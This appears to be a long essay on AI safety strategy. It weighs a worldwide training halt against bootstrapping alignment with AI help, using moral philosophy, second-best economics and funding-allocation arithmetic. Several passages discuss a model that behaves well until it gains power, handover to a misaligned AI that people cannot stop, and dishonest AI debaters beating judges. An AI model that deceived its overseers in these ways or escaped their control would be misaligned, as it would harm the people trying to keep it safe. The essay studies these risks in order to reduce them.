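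Arnold rejects further arguments against a halt. Supporters of Plan A say that a gradual rise in AI's abilities is safer than a long pause followed by a rush. Arnold replies that governments able to choose a gradual rise now could also choose it in 30 years. That holds only if the same governments are still in control when the halt ends. Supporters also say that MIRI's treaty provides no way to end the halt. Arnold answers that its international body could approve new development once researchers had made a convincing case for safety. Larsen thinks that this would turn the halt into Plan A, and that the treaty would meanwhile have held back the practical safety research needed to make such a case.

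The remaining argument is that a halt is politically harder. Larsen thinks it is probably a bit harder, but he isn't sure, because a halt might appeal more to people who dislike technology. Under Plan A, those same voters would have to accept the automation of much of the economy. Arnold thinks a halt amounts to Plan A plus two or three more steps, which would not be especially difficult for a government that had carried out all of Plan A.

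The first year of Plan A is already a halt, since all new training stops while inspectors look for the chips. Governments could therefore start either plan the same way and decide a year later whether to let training resume. By then they would know how many chips they had failed to find and how well the inspections worked. Companies with idle training clusters would also be demanding a decision.

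## Whether to recommend a plan that may be only half followed

Governments that stopped all new AI training for a year might abandon the effort before agreeing on what to do next. Their advisers have to decide whether to recommend a halt that would be best if governments carried it through but might do harm if they didn't. Philosophers have argued about a smaller version of this problem since the 1970s.

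### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the problem its best-known form in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) explains that this is the worst outcome because nobody reviews the book.

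*Actualists* think that what he ought to do depends on what he would in fact do later, so he should decline. *Possibilists* think it depends on what he could do, so he should accept, because he is able to write the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the main objections to both views. A professor who follows possibilism brings about the worst outcome, which is hard to defend when the stakes are high. Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to conclude that he ought to kill the one, even though he could kill nobody.

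Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, thought that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write, though he can't do both. His reason for saying no is that he wouldn't write if he said yes. But in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they point out that this reason would disappear if he did say yes and write.

Suppose an adviser thinks a worldwide halt would be best but expects governments to carry out only part of it. A possibilist, like an actualist, need not recommend the halt, because possibilists only hold people to what they can do themselves. The professor can write the review, but the adviser can't make China sign a treaty or stop the United States from cheating on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a friend who knows that Procrastinate will never write the review. Possibilists can agree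 that the friend should tell him to decline, since that is the best the friend can achieve. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. Nobody should tell the child to turn right, even if hundreds of lives depend on his doing so.

Under both theories, the adviser should predict what governments would do with the advice and compare it with what they would do without it. The dispute matters more for people who can decide whether a plan succeeds. Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, revise actualism to account for the kind of control people have over their own later acts. An outside researcher can reasonably treat a company's likely cheating as a fact about the world. But if the company's chief executive calls a pause unrealistic because companies would cheat, that is much closer to Procrastinate citing his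 own laziness.

An adviser can also give conditional advice, which doesn't work with Feldman's child. She can tell governments to halt together, and tell them what to do instead if too few will join. She can also recommend first steps that make the later ones more likely. In one example from philosophy, Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading moral philosophy instead of playing video games. He *could* give the money either way, so possibilism lets him play. Actualism requires him to read, which seems the better advice. For a halt, the equivalent might be installing monitoring devices on chips before setting a date.

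### How likely full compliance has to be

The adviser's prediction will be uncertain, so she needs to know how likely a full halt must be before recommending it is worth the risk. Suppose her advice, if it has any effect, leads to a full halt with probability p and otherwise to a partial one. Let r be the chance of a good outcome after a full halt, w the chance after a partial halt, and n the chance if governments do nothing. A partial halt is a failure to carry out the plan, so w and n both belong to the fallback. Recommending the halt improves the odds if

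p·r + (1 − p)·w > n, or p > (n − w) / (r − w).

In the invented example, r is 90% and n is 60%. If a partial halt lowers the chance of a good outcome to 40% (w), then p, the chance of a full halt, has to be above 40% to justify recommending the plan. For a pessimist who keeps r at 90% but puts n at 20% and w at 10%, p only has to be above 12.5%. If a partial halt is no worse than doing nothing, any chance of a full halt is enough.

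A halt can therefore be worth recommending even if it will probably never happen. The adviser should worry much more about whether a partial halt would be worse for the world than no halt.

### The theory of second best

A halt that is only half followed won't necessarily bring half the benefit. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why with their theorem of the *second best*. If the best possible arrangement has to meet several conditions and one of them can't be met, then meeting the others is, in general, no longer the best policy, even if it is still possible. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, quotes an illustration. Someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford matches the ideal in two respects out of three and the Mercedes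 in none.

Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, works through an example with taxes. People spend their money on three goods that they value equally, and a tax that nobody can remove has doubled the price of the first. The best tax on the second good would be zero without that tax, but is about 26% with it. Abolishing an existing tax of up to 61% on the second good makes people worse off, because the first tax already pushes them towards that good and abolishing the second tax pushes them further.

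The theorem is easy to overuse. Wiens explains that the original conditions are still the right ones to meet if the problem is "separable", meaning roughly that a failure in one part doesn't change what is best in the others. In an earlier paper, *Assessing ideal theories*, Wiens (2016) argues that the theorem is no general objection to aiming reforms at an ideal. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng went further, arguing that policymakers who don't know which way to depart from the ideal rules should follow them. Lipsey answers that Ng's assumptions favour leaving things as they are, and that more realistic assumptions don't favour any particular policy in general.

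The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a partial pause does harm, but campaigners can't assume that the pause does some good. Both they and their critics have to look at how the parts of a halt affect one another.

### A pause that too few countries join

A country benefits much more from pausing its own AI companies if other countries pause theirs. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose distinguishes the ideal pause from the most realistic one, in which she expects a few Western countries to take part while AI keeps improving elsewhere, somewhat more slowly. She predicts that the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories outside the pause, some without leaving home. Illegal laboratories inside the pause would rent computers abroad. Governments outside it would invest more in AI to get ahead while they could. Safety researchers in the pausing countries would be slowed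 by needing official approval for their work. As other countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to end the pause quickly, or be tempted to attack their rivals' data centres.

If she is right about most of this, w is below n. Some supporters of a halt agree with part of her argument and warn that partial adoption slows the most careful developers while the reckless ones continue. The countries that stay out of a partial halt tend to be those that care least about the danger.

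A critic of the essay replied that serious advocates want national rules as a step towards a treaty, and that a treaty can allow its members to resume work if outsiders race ahead. He acknowledged that rules can favour those who break them, since Canada has no nuclear weapons and North Korea does. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of the bomb, and South Africa gave up its programme. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that a global agreement will follow, and asked whether a pause would be worse than no pause if no agreement followed.

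The critic is right that treaties can adapt, but a country that has lost its lead can't get it back by amending a treaty. An American slowdown of a few months might reduce the lead only slightly, but one of several years could eliminate it.

The two also start from very different estimates of the danger. In the discussion of her essay, Belrose put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 1–2%. That estimate makes n so high that even a perfect halt could add almost nothing, and she thinks a successful one would carry a large risk of tyranny. Someone who puts n at 20% could accept all her other predictions and still think a few extra months for safety research are worth the trouble they cause.

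The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 was a small test of restricting one company, but a rough one because Anthropic could keep training. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Anthropic could comply only by switching off its best models for everyone, and it pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that worried the government. The order inconvenienced Anthropic's customers and left much of the danger in place.

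Anthropic prefers a conditional pause. According to an account by Fudan University, it proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop at the same time, and that each be able to verify that the others have stopped. Governments could do the same by writing a treaty that takes effect only once certain countries have ratified it. If too few ratify it, nobody has to stop, and the chance of a good outcome stays at n instead of falling to w. An adviser could then recommend the treaty however unlikely it is to take effect, as long as r is higher than n.

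This protection also lets any country on the list block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and still had not taken effect thirty years later. For AI, a shorter list of countries that have both leading laboratories and large numbers of advanced chips would probably be enough to start with. The condition prevents a halt from starting with too few members, but it can't stop one of them from cheating or leaving five years later.

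### A bootstrapping plan with steps missing

Companies can also half follow a bootstrapping plan. In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described what he thought developers would and should do if very powerful AI arrived soon. In his example, Magma, the imaginary developer from Redwood's blog, could build such an AI and feared that somebody else would cause a catastrophe if Magma held back.

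The simplest plan was ordinary training on human feedback. Shlegeris saw two ways this could go wrong. The model might learn to manipulate less knowledgeable raters, or it might behave well only until it had real power, as two of the king's daughters do in *King Lear*. His improved plan addressed the first problem as OpenAI's 2022 plan did, by having AIs help the raters. For the second, testers would create situations that would look to the model like a chance to do something catastrophic, and watch what it did.

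Suppose Magma uses the AI helpers but skips these tests. The helpers catch many ordinary mistakes, so the model's work improves and managers trust the model with more. But nobody has checked how it behaves when it thinks it could take over. If the managers would have been more cautious without those good results, following half of the plan may be more dangerous than following none of it.

Some safety measures help even if the company doesn't follow the rest of the plan. Better computer security makes it harder for anyone to steal a model, and cutting a model off from the internet limits the damage it can do. An adviser can recommend these to any company. She should be more careful about recommending that a company have AI do more of its alignment research, because the benefit depends on tests and delays that the company may skip.

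Companies are also more likely to skip some steps than others. Automating research improves a company's products, while waiting for safety test results costs it money, so a company in a hurry will automate first. Anyone forecasting how a half-followed bootstrapping plan would turn out can reasonably assume that the company will do the profitable steps and skip most of the expensive ones.

### What is left after each plan fails

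People who want a halt often argue that it is the safer plan to fail at, because the world can still try something else if the campaign fails, but may never get another chance if people hand over to a misaligned AI. One supporter added that a halt would be a success, at least for a while, even if governments had only meant to be careful and got there by accident.

Much of this is true, but it compares the mildest way for one plan to fail with the worst way for the other, although both plans can fail early or late.

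| What goes wrong | What is left | Can people try again? |
|---|---|---|
| No government agrees to a halt | About the same situation, with less time | Yes |
| Too few countries join the halt | Careful countries have lost some of their lead | Probably, at a cost |
| The halt collapses after ten years | More safety research, and perhaps far more chips | Perhaps, but the race may be much faster |
| A company finds that it can't align its next model | A model it can still shut down | Yes, if it stops |
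| A company hands over to a misaligned AI without noticing | An AI that people may be unable to stop | Probably not |

The outcome in the last row is the strongest reason to be more suspicious of bootstrapping than of a halt. But estimates of r for bootstrapping should already include the chance of that outcome. If they do, marking the plan down again for being irreversible counts the same danger twice.

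A plan deserves separate credit if it can be tried again. If a campaign for a halt has a 10% chance of success and campaigners can make two independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. If the first failure makes politicians tired of the subject and halves the second attempt's chance of success, the total is 14.5%, which is still higher than the 10% from a single attempt.

A failed attempt does more harm if it spoils a much better opportunity, as in Bostrom's warning that an ignored alarm weakens the next one. Suppose a campaign for a halt has a 2% chance of success now, but would have a 30% chance if it waited for an accident. Campaigning now makes a halt less likely overall if it lowers that later chance by more than about 1.4 percentage points. A campaign that is very unlikely to succeed soon therefore has to be careful about its reputation.

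The record so far is mildly reassuring. The 2023 open letter didn't get any major laboratory to pause, yet by 2026 governments and companies were discussing limits more seriously than before. The letter may have done harm that nobody can see, but it clearly didn't end the discussion. The history of nuclear testing is similarly encouraging. The moratorium that began in 1958 collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but two years later every nuclear power except France signed a treaty banning tests above ground.

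A halt that succeeds can also be hard to undo. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) lists the test ban and the bans on human cloning among restrictions that governments may never lift. If aligned AI could cure diseases, many people would die because of a halt that lasted decades too long. But people could still end the halt, whereas they might not be able to remove a misaligned AI from power.

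### Working on a plan, predicting it and endorsing it

In a 2023 talk, Shlegeris presented his favourite plan at the time for aligning powerful AI. When he published the talk, he added an introduction saying he regretted how relaxed he had sounded. He thought there was a 10–20% chance that AI would take over if laboratories followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called this risk objectively unacceptable.

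He explained how he had lost sight of it. His own estimate of the risk used to be much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people more pessimistic than he was, so 10–20% had come to feel low. He also saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and left it to others to prevent such desperate situations. Conversations with Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for laboratories, changed his mind about how to present the plan.

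He kept working on it because he still expected that developers would probably do something even riskier, so getting them to do at least this well seemed worthwhile. But he had also become more hopeful about coordination, and thought it plausible to aim for a total risk of about 1%. One way to achieve that would be to spread the automation of research over a decade instead of a year.

Listeners can easily confuse what Shlegeris predicted, what he worked on, and what he endorsed. He predicted that developers would do something like the plan or worse, which is a claim about how likely the plan is to be carried out. He worked on it because he thought he could make the outcome better. After thinking about the risk again, he did not endorse it as a reasonable thing for companies to do to the world. Similarly, a doctor who gives clean needles to heroin addicts expects many of them to keep injecting,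 and she can make it less dangerous without recommending heroin.

His numbers also show why people who endorse a plan need to state what they are comparing it with. If avoiding takeover counts as success, a 10–20% risk of takeover means an r of 80–90%. He found that risk unacceptable, even though this r is much higher than the 60% for bootstrapping in the invented example. He could consistently prefer the plan to a careless race but oppose it as a substitute for coordination.

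The work can still do harm when the three are kept apart, because a company can point to the safety researchers it employs as a reason to go ahead, whatever they think of its plans. Someone who works on bootstrapping but considers it unacceptable therefore has a reason to say so publicly, particularly if they work for the company.

### Saying that one would prefer a halt

One supporter of a halt has made a similar request. He wants everyone who believes in the danger but thinks a halt is infeasible to say consistently that they would prefer a halt if they could get one. Many opponents of a halt simply want powerful AI soon, and a politician who hears "you'll never get a halt" can't tell the two groups apart. He also thinks one possible misunderstanding is worse than the other, because hearing "proceed with caution" makes a politician who favours a shutdown less cautious, while hearing "shut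 it down" makes one who favours careful progress more cautious.

He described meeting a former MIRI researcher while handing out flyers for PauseAI. The researcher was very worried about extinction but wouldn't sign the group's petition because they thought a shutdown wasn't feasible. This puzzled him, since he saw little connection between whether a shutdown is feasible and whether it is good to ask for one.

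He was mostly right. Suppose a senator asks 100 experts about a halt. Seventy would prefer one but expect it to fail, and they reply only that it is unrealistic. The senator will wrongly conclude that hardly any experts want a halt, and will have one less reason to support it. The experts could correct this by adding that they would prefer a halt. One person who answered the request already does this. He expects governments to keep building AI despite any ban and works on alignment for that reason, but he still says publicly that everything should be shut down.

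The request has limits. Belrose doesn't prefer a halt, and Larsen prefers Plan A, so neither should claim otherwise just to seem cautious. A petition can also do more than express a preference. Someone who thinks it would most likely lead to a long pause by the United States alone, and that this would be worse than no pause, has a good reason not to sign. "It will never happen" is a much weaker reason, because a petition that achieves nothing usually does little harm.

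The word "halt" can hide this difference. An expert might favour a joint halt by the United States and China, oppose a five-year halt by the United States alone, and have no objection to a three-month one. A senator who hears only that the expert supports a halt may vote for the five-year version.

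## Backing one plan or spreading effort over several

An expert who would prefer a halt can still spend her career on bootstrapping, and a foundation can fund work on both. People call such a mixture a portfolio, but they use the word in two senses. A field has a portfolio of preparations if some of its members draft treaties while others study how to align models. The world would have a portfolio of outcomes if it carried out several plans at once and benefited from each, as an investor earns something from both shares and bonds.

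The world usually can't split its effort between a halt and a race. At any given time frontier development either stops or continues, so nobody can get part of the benefit of each. A partial halt, in which some countries stop while others race, may be worse than either. A controlled slowdown uses both a halt and AI's help, but mostly one after the other.

People can prepare for both a halt and a race, even though only one will happen. A country can similarly train diplomats and soldiers in the same year, although it will later be either at peace or at war. Whether preparing for both is worthwhile depends on how much each extra bit of effort helps and on what would make each line of work fail.

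### Splitting one budget

Suppose a funder can pay for theory, auditing, or both, and that success in either is enough to align the next generation of AI. Again with invented numbers, theory has a 10% chance of success at full effort and auditing has a 30% chance.

| What the funder does | Theory succeeds | Auditing succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for both in full, and they fail independently | 10% | 30% | 37% |
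| Pays for both in full, but theory works only where auditing does | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Puts a single budget into auditing | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Splits that budget evenly, and half the effort keeps half of each chance | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| Splits it evenly, and half the effort keeps 80% of each chance | 8% | 24% | 30% |
| Gives auditing three quarters of it, with the same diminishing returns | 6% | 27% | 32% |

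The rows with a split budget assume that theory and auditing fail independently. With enough money for both, the funder gains seven percentage points from adding theory if theory can succeed where auditing fails, and nothing otherwise. With a single budget, an even split is much worse than backing auditing alone if half the money buys half the chance. If half the money buys 80% of the chance, an even split is about as good as auditing alone, and a split that favours auditing is slightly better.

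Spreading effort over several plans is better than backing one when returns diminish and the plans fail for different reasons. Both conditions are needed. For example, if half the effort keeps 80% of each plan's chance of success but theory works only where auditing does, an even split has a 24% chance of success, compared with 30% for auditing alone.

The table also applies only when success in either effort would be enough. A treaty, however, needs both willing governments and devices that can monitor chips, so a funder who pays only for diplomacy may get a signed agreement that nobody can enforce. When a plan needs two things and has neither, some money has to go to each, however promising one of them looks.

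Unlike a large funder, an individual with one career or $10,000 to give can rarely push a whole line of work into diminishing returns. By the formula for a little extra work, she should therefore put all of it wherever it adds most. Donations across the field can still be diverse even if hers are not. This becomes a problem when thousands of people judge the same line to be best and all move to it at once.

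### The case for spreading

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens argues for plans with several actions that rely on different conditions, so that one action can work where another doesn't. He contrasts these breadth-first plans with depth-first plans, which are chains of steps that fail if any step's condition is false. His main example of a depth-first plan is Google DeepMind's approach, which has eight conditions. If three independent conditions are each 70% likely to be true, a plan that needs all three has a 34% chance of working, while a plan that needs only one has a 97% chance.

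Real plans won't get near 97%, because actions that look different often depend on the same unlisted condition. If all three actions depend on no one stealing the model, and there is a 20% chance that someone does, the 97% falls to 78%.

Dickens thinks breadth matters most in a plan's basic assumptions, because a few large ones largely determine its chance of success. He wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and governments to require different plans for different speeds of AI progress. This would take very little effort, since writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. One reader suggested paying people to write stories in which AIs behave well, hoping that models trained on them would imitate those AIs. The reader expected only a small effect, but liked that the idea wouldn't interfere with anyone else's work.

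Another proposal is to divide researchers according to how hard alignment may turn out to be. If there is a 75% chance that it is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it solves itself, 75% of the work should go into methods for the hard case. This is a decent rule of thumb, but it is exactly right only if each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success in every case. It fails for the last 5%, because nobody needs to work on a problem that solves itself. And if a few dozen engineers would be enough for the easy case, a funder should hire them first and assign everyone else to the hard one. The proposal does allow adjustments for the time available and people's skills.

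In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says he would rather have a "playbook" than a plan. He thinks people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail by default, as when starting a company. But he thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He therefore looks for "plays" that help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, even if people badly neglect the others. His four plays are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful AI company that is more careful than its rivals, and security against the theft of models.

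A small success in standards might be a voluntary, fairly loose rule under which several leading laboratories promise not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities, or train much larger models, without strong evidence of security and alignment. Laboratories that refused would find it harder to attract staff and customers. Anyone who invented a good alignment method could expect to be paid for it, and a government that decided to regulate AI could copy the standard and hire the people who wrote it. Karnofsky accepts that companies could evade such a rule, but thinks it would still change how they behave.

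Some of the plays fit his description better than others. He can think of only a far-fetched case in which security alone makes up for failure elsewhere. He calls helping an AI company the trickiest play and the one that could do the most harm, and he discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president.

Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 as Sequent, applies the same thinking to research. It doesn't know of any single approach that is highly likely to work, so it wants to pursue several that could each fail, such as the mathematics of how neural networks learn and ways for AIs to supervise one another. It puts them in one organisation because it expects a partial success in one to fill a gap in another. For instance, learning theory might show when in training a developer can best influence a model, and supervision methods might show which behaviour to reward then.

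Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't devote all resources to one approach even if superintelligence seemed very close. Extra spending on a favoured approach usually brings diminishing returns. He also expects people to keep arguing about when superintelligence will arrive until perhaps a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model, so there may never be a signal to drop the other approaches.

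### The case for concentrating

Critics of the playbook think the odds are so bad by default that only a plan would improve them enough. They think four modest improvements would leave the odds almost as bad.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an investor asks a security expert to advise a startup that is building trading drones and whose head doesn't take security seriously. The investor argues that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance still rounds to zero. A project that starts with a 15% chance is worth improving, because the same fivefold change in its odds would raise that chance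 to 47%.

On this view, a field with several hopeless projects should give up on most of them and look for one that has a real chance, rather than try to make each one a little less hopeless. In the dialogue, the expert doubts that even a special adviser could save the startup, and thinks one of the founders has to understand security.

With this curve, the case for concentrating effort is even stronger than the dialogue suggests. Suppose that each unit of effort doubles a project's odds of success, and that two independent projects start at 1% each. Ten units on one project raise its chance to 91%. Five units on each raise both to 24%, which gives a 43% chance that at least one succeeds. As long as every unit multiplies the odds by the same factor, backing a single project is the best choice, whatever the projects' starting odds.

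That is a demanding assumption. The first ten good researchers on a problem may double the odds of solving it, but the hundredth group of ten probably won't. People also don't know where they are on the curve. Suppose an investor is 90% sure that a project is hopeless, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its probability of success is 15%. Multiplying the odds by five then raises the probability of success by about three percentage points on average, which could easily justify the effort.

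Security engineers have another reason to distrust relying on several safeguards at once. *Security Mindset* explains that a secure system needs a positive argument for its security that makes very few assumptions, each nearly certain. Several imperfect checks on an AI don't provide such an argument, because a capable model might find a gap they all share. Researchers who think this way would rather fund the search for one method they fully understand than add another check.

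Campaigns may have thresholds too. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that their own group, ControlAI, would have about a 10% chance of getting an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They believe a government will accept the downsides of a ban only if it is under pressure from many parts of society at once, since officials can ignore one small faction. They also keep to a single message, the risk of extinction, because they expect people who merely dislike AI to settle for weak laws. They think the average person must see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. A campaign that divided the same number of advertisements among five messages might leave people remembering none of them.

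These estimates come from people who are asking for money, and others will put the chances much lower. Even if the estimates are right, the threshold doesn't justify putting unlimited money into one plan. The first $50 million buys ten percentage points and the next $450 million buys twenty, so each extra dollar buys less than a quarter as much. After the first $50 million, a funder should still compare further spending with other uses of the money.

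ControlAI also spreads its effort over many countries. It wants to repeat its British campaign in the rest of the G7, and with another $5 million or so it would put at least one person in many other countries, because it can't tell in advance which governments will respond. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, which helped bring about several parliamentary hearings. The single message has to reach people many times before it works, but an employee in Ottawa can achieve something without a colleague in Rome.

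### Whether the plans get in each other's way

The comparison so far assumes that funding one line of work doesn't affect the other's chances. But if paying for theory in full draws good people away from auditing, and auditing's chance falls from 30% to less than about 22%, the funder would do better without theory. Resolution acknowledges a risk of this kind, since too few experienced researchers are available to found new organisations and it may be recruiting the same ones.

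The more serious worry about backing both a halt and bootstrapping is political. Some supporters of a halt fear that safety research makes racing look safe. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a gathering of PauseAI supporters. In the comments, one reader remarked, apparently as a joke, that in the worst case technical safety work might show us how to build advanced AI safely and so speed up its development. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would object to a real solution, but it doesn't apply to people who fear a partial one, which could give companies the confidence to continue without making it safe to do so.

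Companies probably would not slow down if safety researchers stayed away. MichaelDickens estimates that about 100 times as much is invested in making AI more capable as in alignment. Karnofsky says most people who push AI forward don't worry about extinction, so they won't stop just because worried people refuse to join them. Governments are easier to reassure, especially if a company's own safety researchers seem unworried.

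According to Miotti and colleagues, researchers at AI companies often worry about extinction and arrange their lives around it, but don't discuss it in public. Sam Altman once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. When a US senator asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman didn't correct the senator and talked about employment.

Employees may keep quiet because they expect to lose influence if they call for a halt. Some evidence from politics, though not from inside companies, suggests that people overestimate how much they would lose by speaking plainly. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour recalls policy experts warning that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding rules. ControlAI raised both anyway, and 120 lawmakers have publicly supported its campaign. But a lawmaker gives up little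 by supporting a statement, while a company can exclude an outspoken employee from important meetings. More than 1,200 AI workers signed a petition for a slowdown in July, which suggests that speaking out is easier in a group.

Dividing the work between insiders and outsiders would also help, because people inside a laboratory can do research that needs its newest models, and people outside can announce bad news. Resolution chose to stay independent partly because it "might need to yell" if it finds only obstacles. Irving runs an alignment organisation and also favours a slowdown, two positions that are supposed to conflict. When 80,000 Hours asked him when to slow down, he answered "Now". He thinks it would be hard for one company to do so alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough.

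Some of the conflict comes from labels. Max Tegmark divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this framing counterproductive. The framing leaves out people who would prefer a halt but work on alignment.

### Work that helps either way

Irving wants his researchers to value a proof that a method fails as highly as a proof that it works. Evidence that alignment is hard could persuade governments to pause. If they don't pause, researchers can learn from that evidence which problem their next method has to overcome.

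Irving gives an example from research on debate. One proposal for checking an AI that knows more than its supervisors is to have two AIs argue and let a person judge, in the hope that the honest one can always expose the other's mistake. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with people debating physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She and her colleagues found and countered several tricks that let liars win, but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could locate, then say that an honest opponent could surely point to any flaw. Irving says there is still no good solution.

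This result doesn't make alignment any harder than it was. It can improve the fallback by keeping a company from relying on a form of debate that rewards liars. It can also make a halt more likely, because diplomats can use it to explain why developers need more time, although a physics debate probably won't alarm many ministers.

Protecting models from theft also serves both plans. A stolen model can let a careless developer catch up with a careful one during a race, or give a country a forbidden system during a halt. Karnofsky thinks imperfect security could matter a lot if it made each theft take months. A funder can pay for security without deciding how likely a halt is, but should still check how much it would help, since a project that helps both plans slightly may be worth less than one that helps a single plan a lot.

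### Where the money goes

The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Most of its AI teams plan for both early and late arrival of transformative AI, while one plans specifically for its arrival within a few years. Coefficient Giving also makes some very large bets. It approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

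*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the main funders will give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient, though the figures are often guesses and include some double-counting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, most clearly favours restricting AI. His priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches. The fund expects to give about $30 million, less than 2% of the total.

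The halt's full share is larger, since Tallinn also supports other work and other funders pay for AI policy. Even so, ControlAI's $50 million would be only about 3% of the total. When *One Year of PauseAI UK* appeared, PauseAI's British branch had money only until the end of June 2026. A small campaign might not be able to use $160 million well, so equal shares would make no sense. But if returns diminish, the first million for a neglected campaign should do more than another million for a crowded field, unless the campaign is so far below its threshold that a million achieves nothing.

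Resolution thinks most safety research inside the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. Irving describes the strategies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as versions of the same mixture. Each company trains its models to have a good character, uses models to help supervise stronger ones, and monitors its models for bad behaviour. The details differ, but all their evidence comes from models that aren't superintelligent. If the mixture stops working beyond human level, it may fail at all three companies together, in which case having three companies try it would be little better than having one.

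The companies do fund some different approaches outside their own labs. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers, and says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. This is a sensible hedge but a small one, less than a twentieth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

Far more money may be coming. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders were worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Only some of this will go to AI safety. The donors' wealth also depends on an AI company, and a long halt would probably cut the value of any shares they still held. That gives them a reason to favour bootstrapping even if they mean well, and some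 campaigners already expect the money to go to technical researchers who won't upset the industry. Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares early, or by letting people with no stake in AI companies choose the grants.

Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. A campaign that closes for lack of funds this winter would have to find new staff and rebuild its contacts before it could use a large gift. So funders who are unsure about a halt have some reason to keep a few such campaigns going until they know more.
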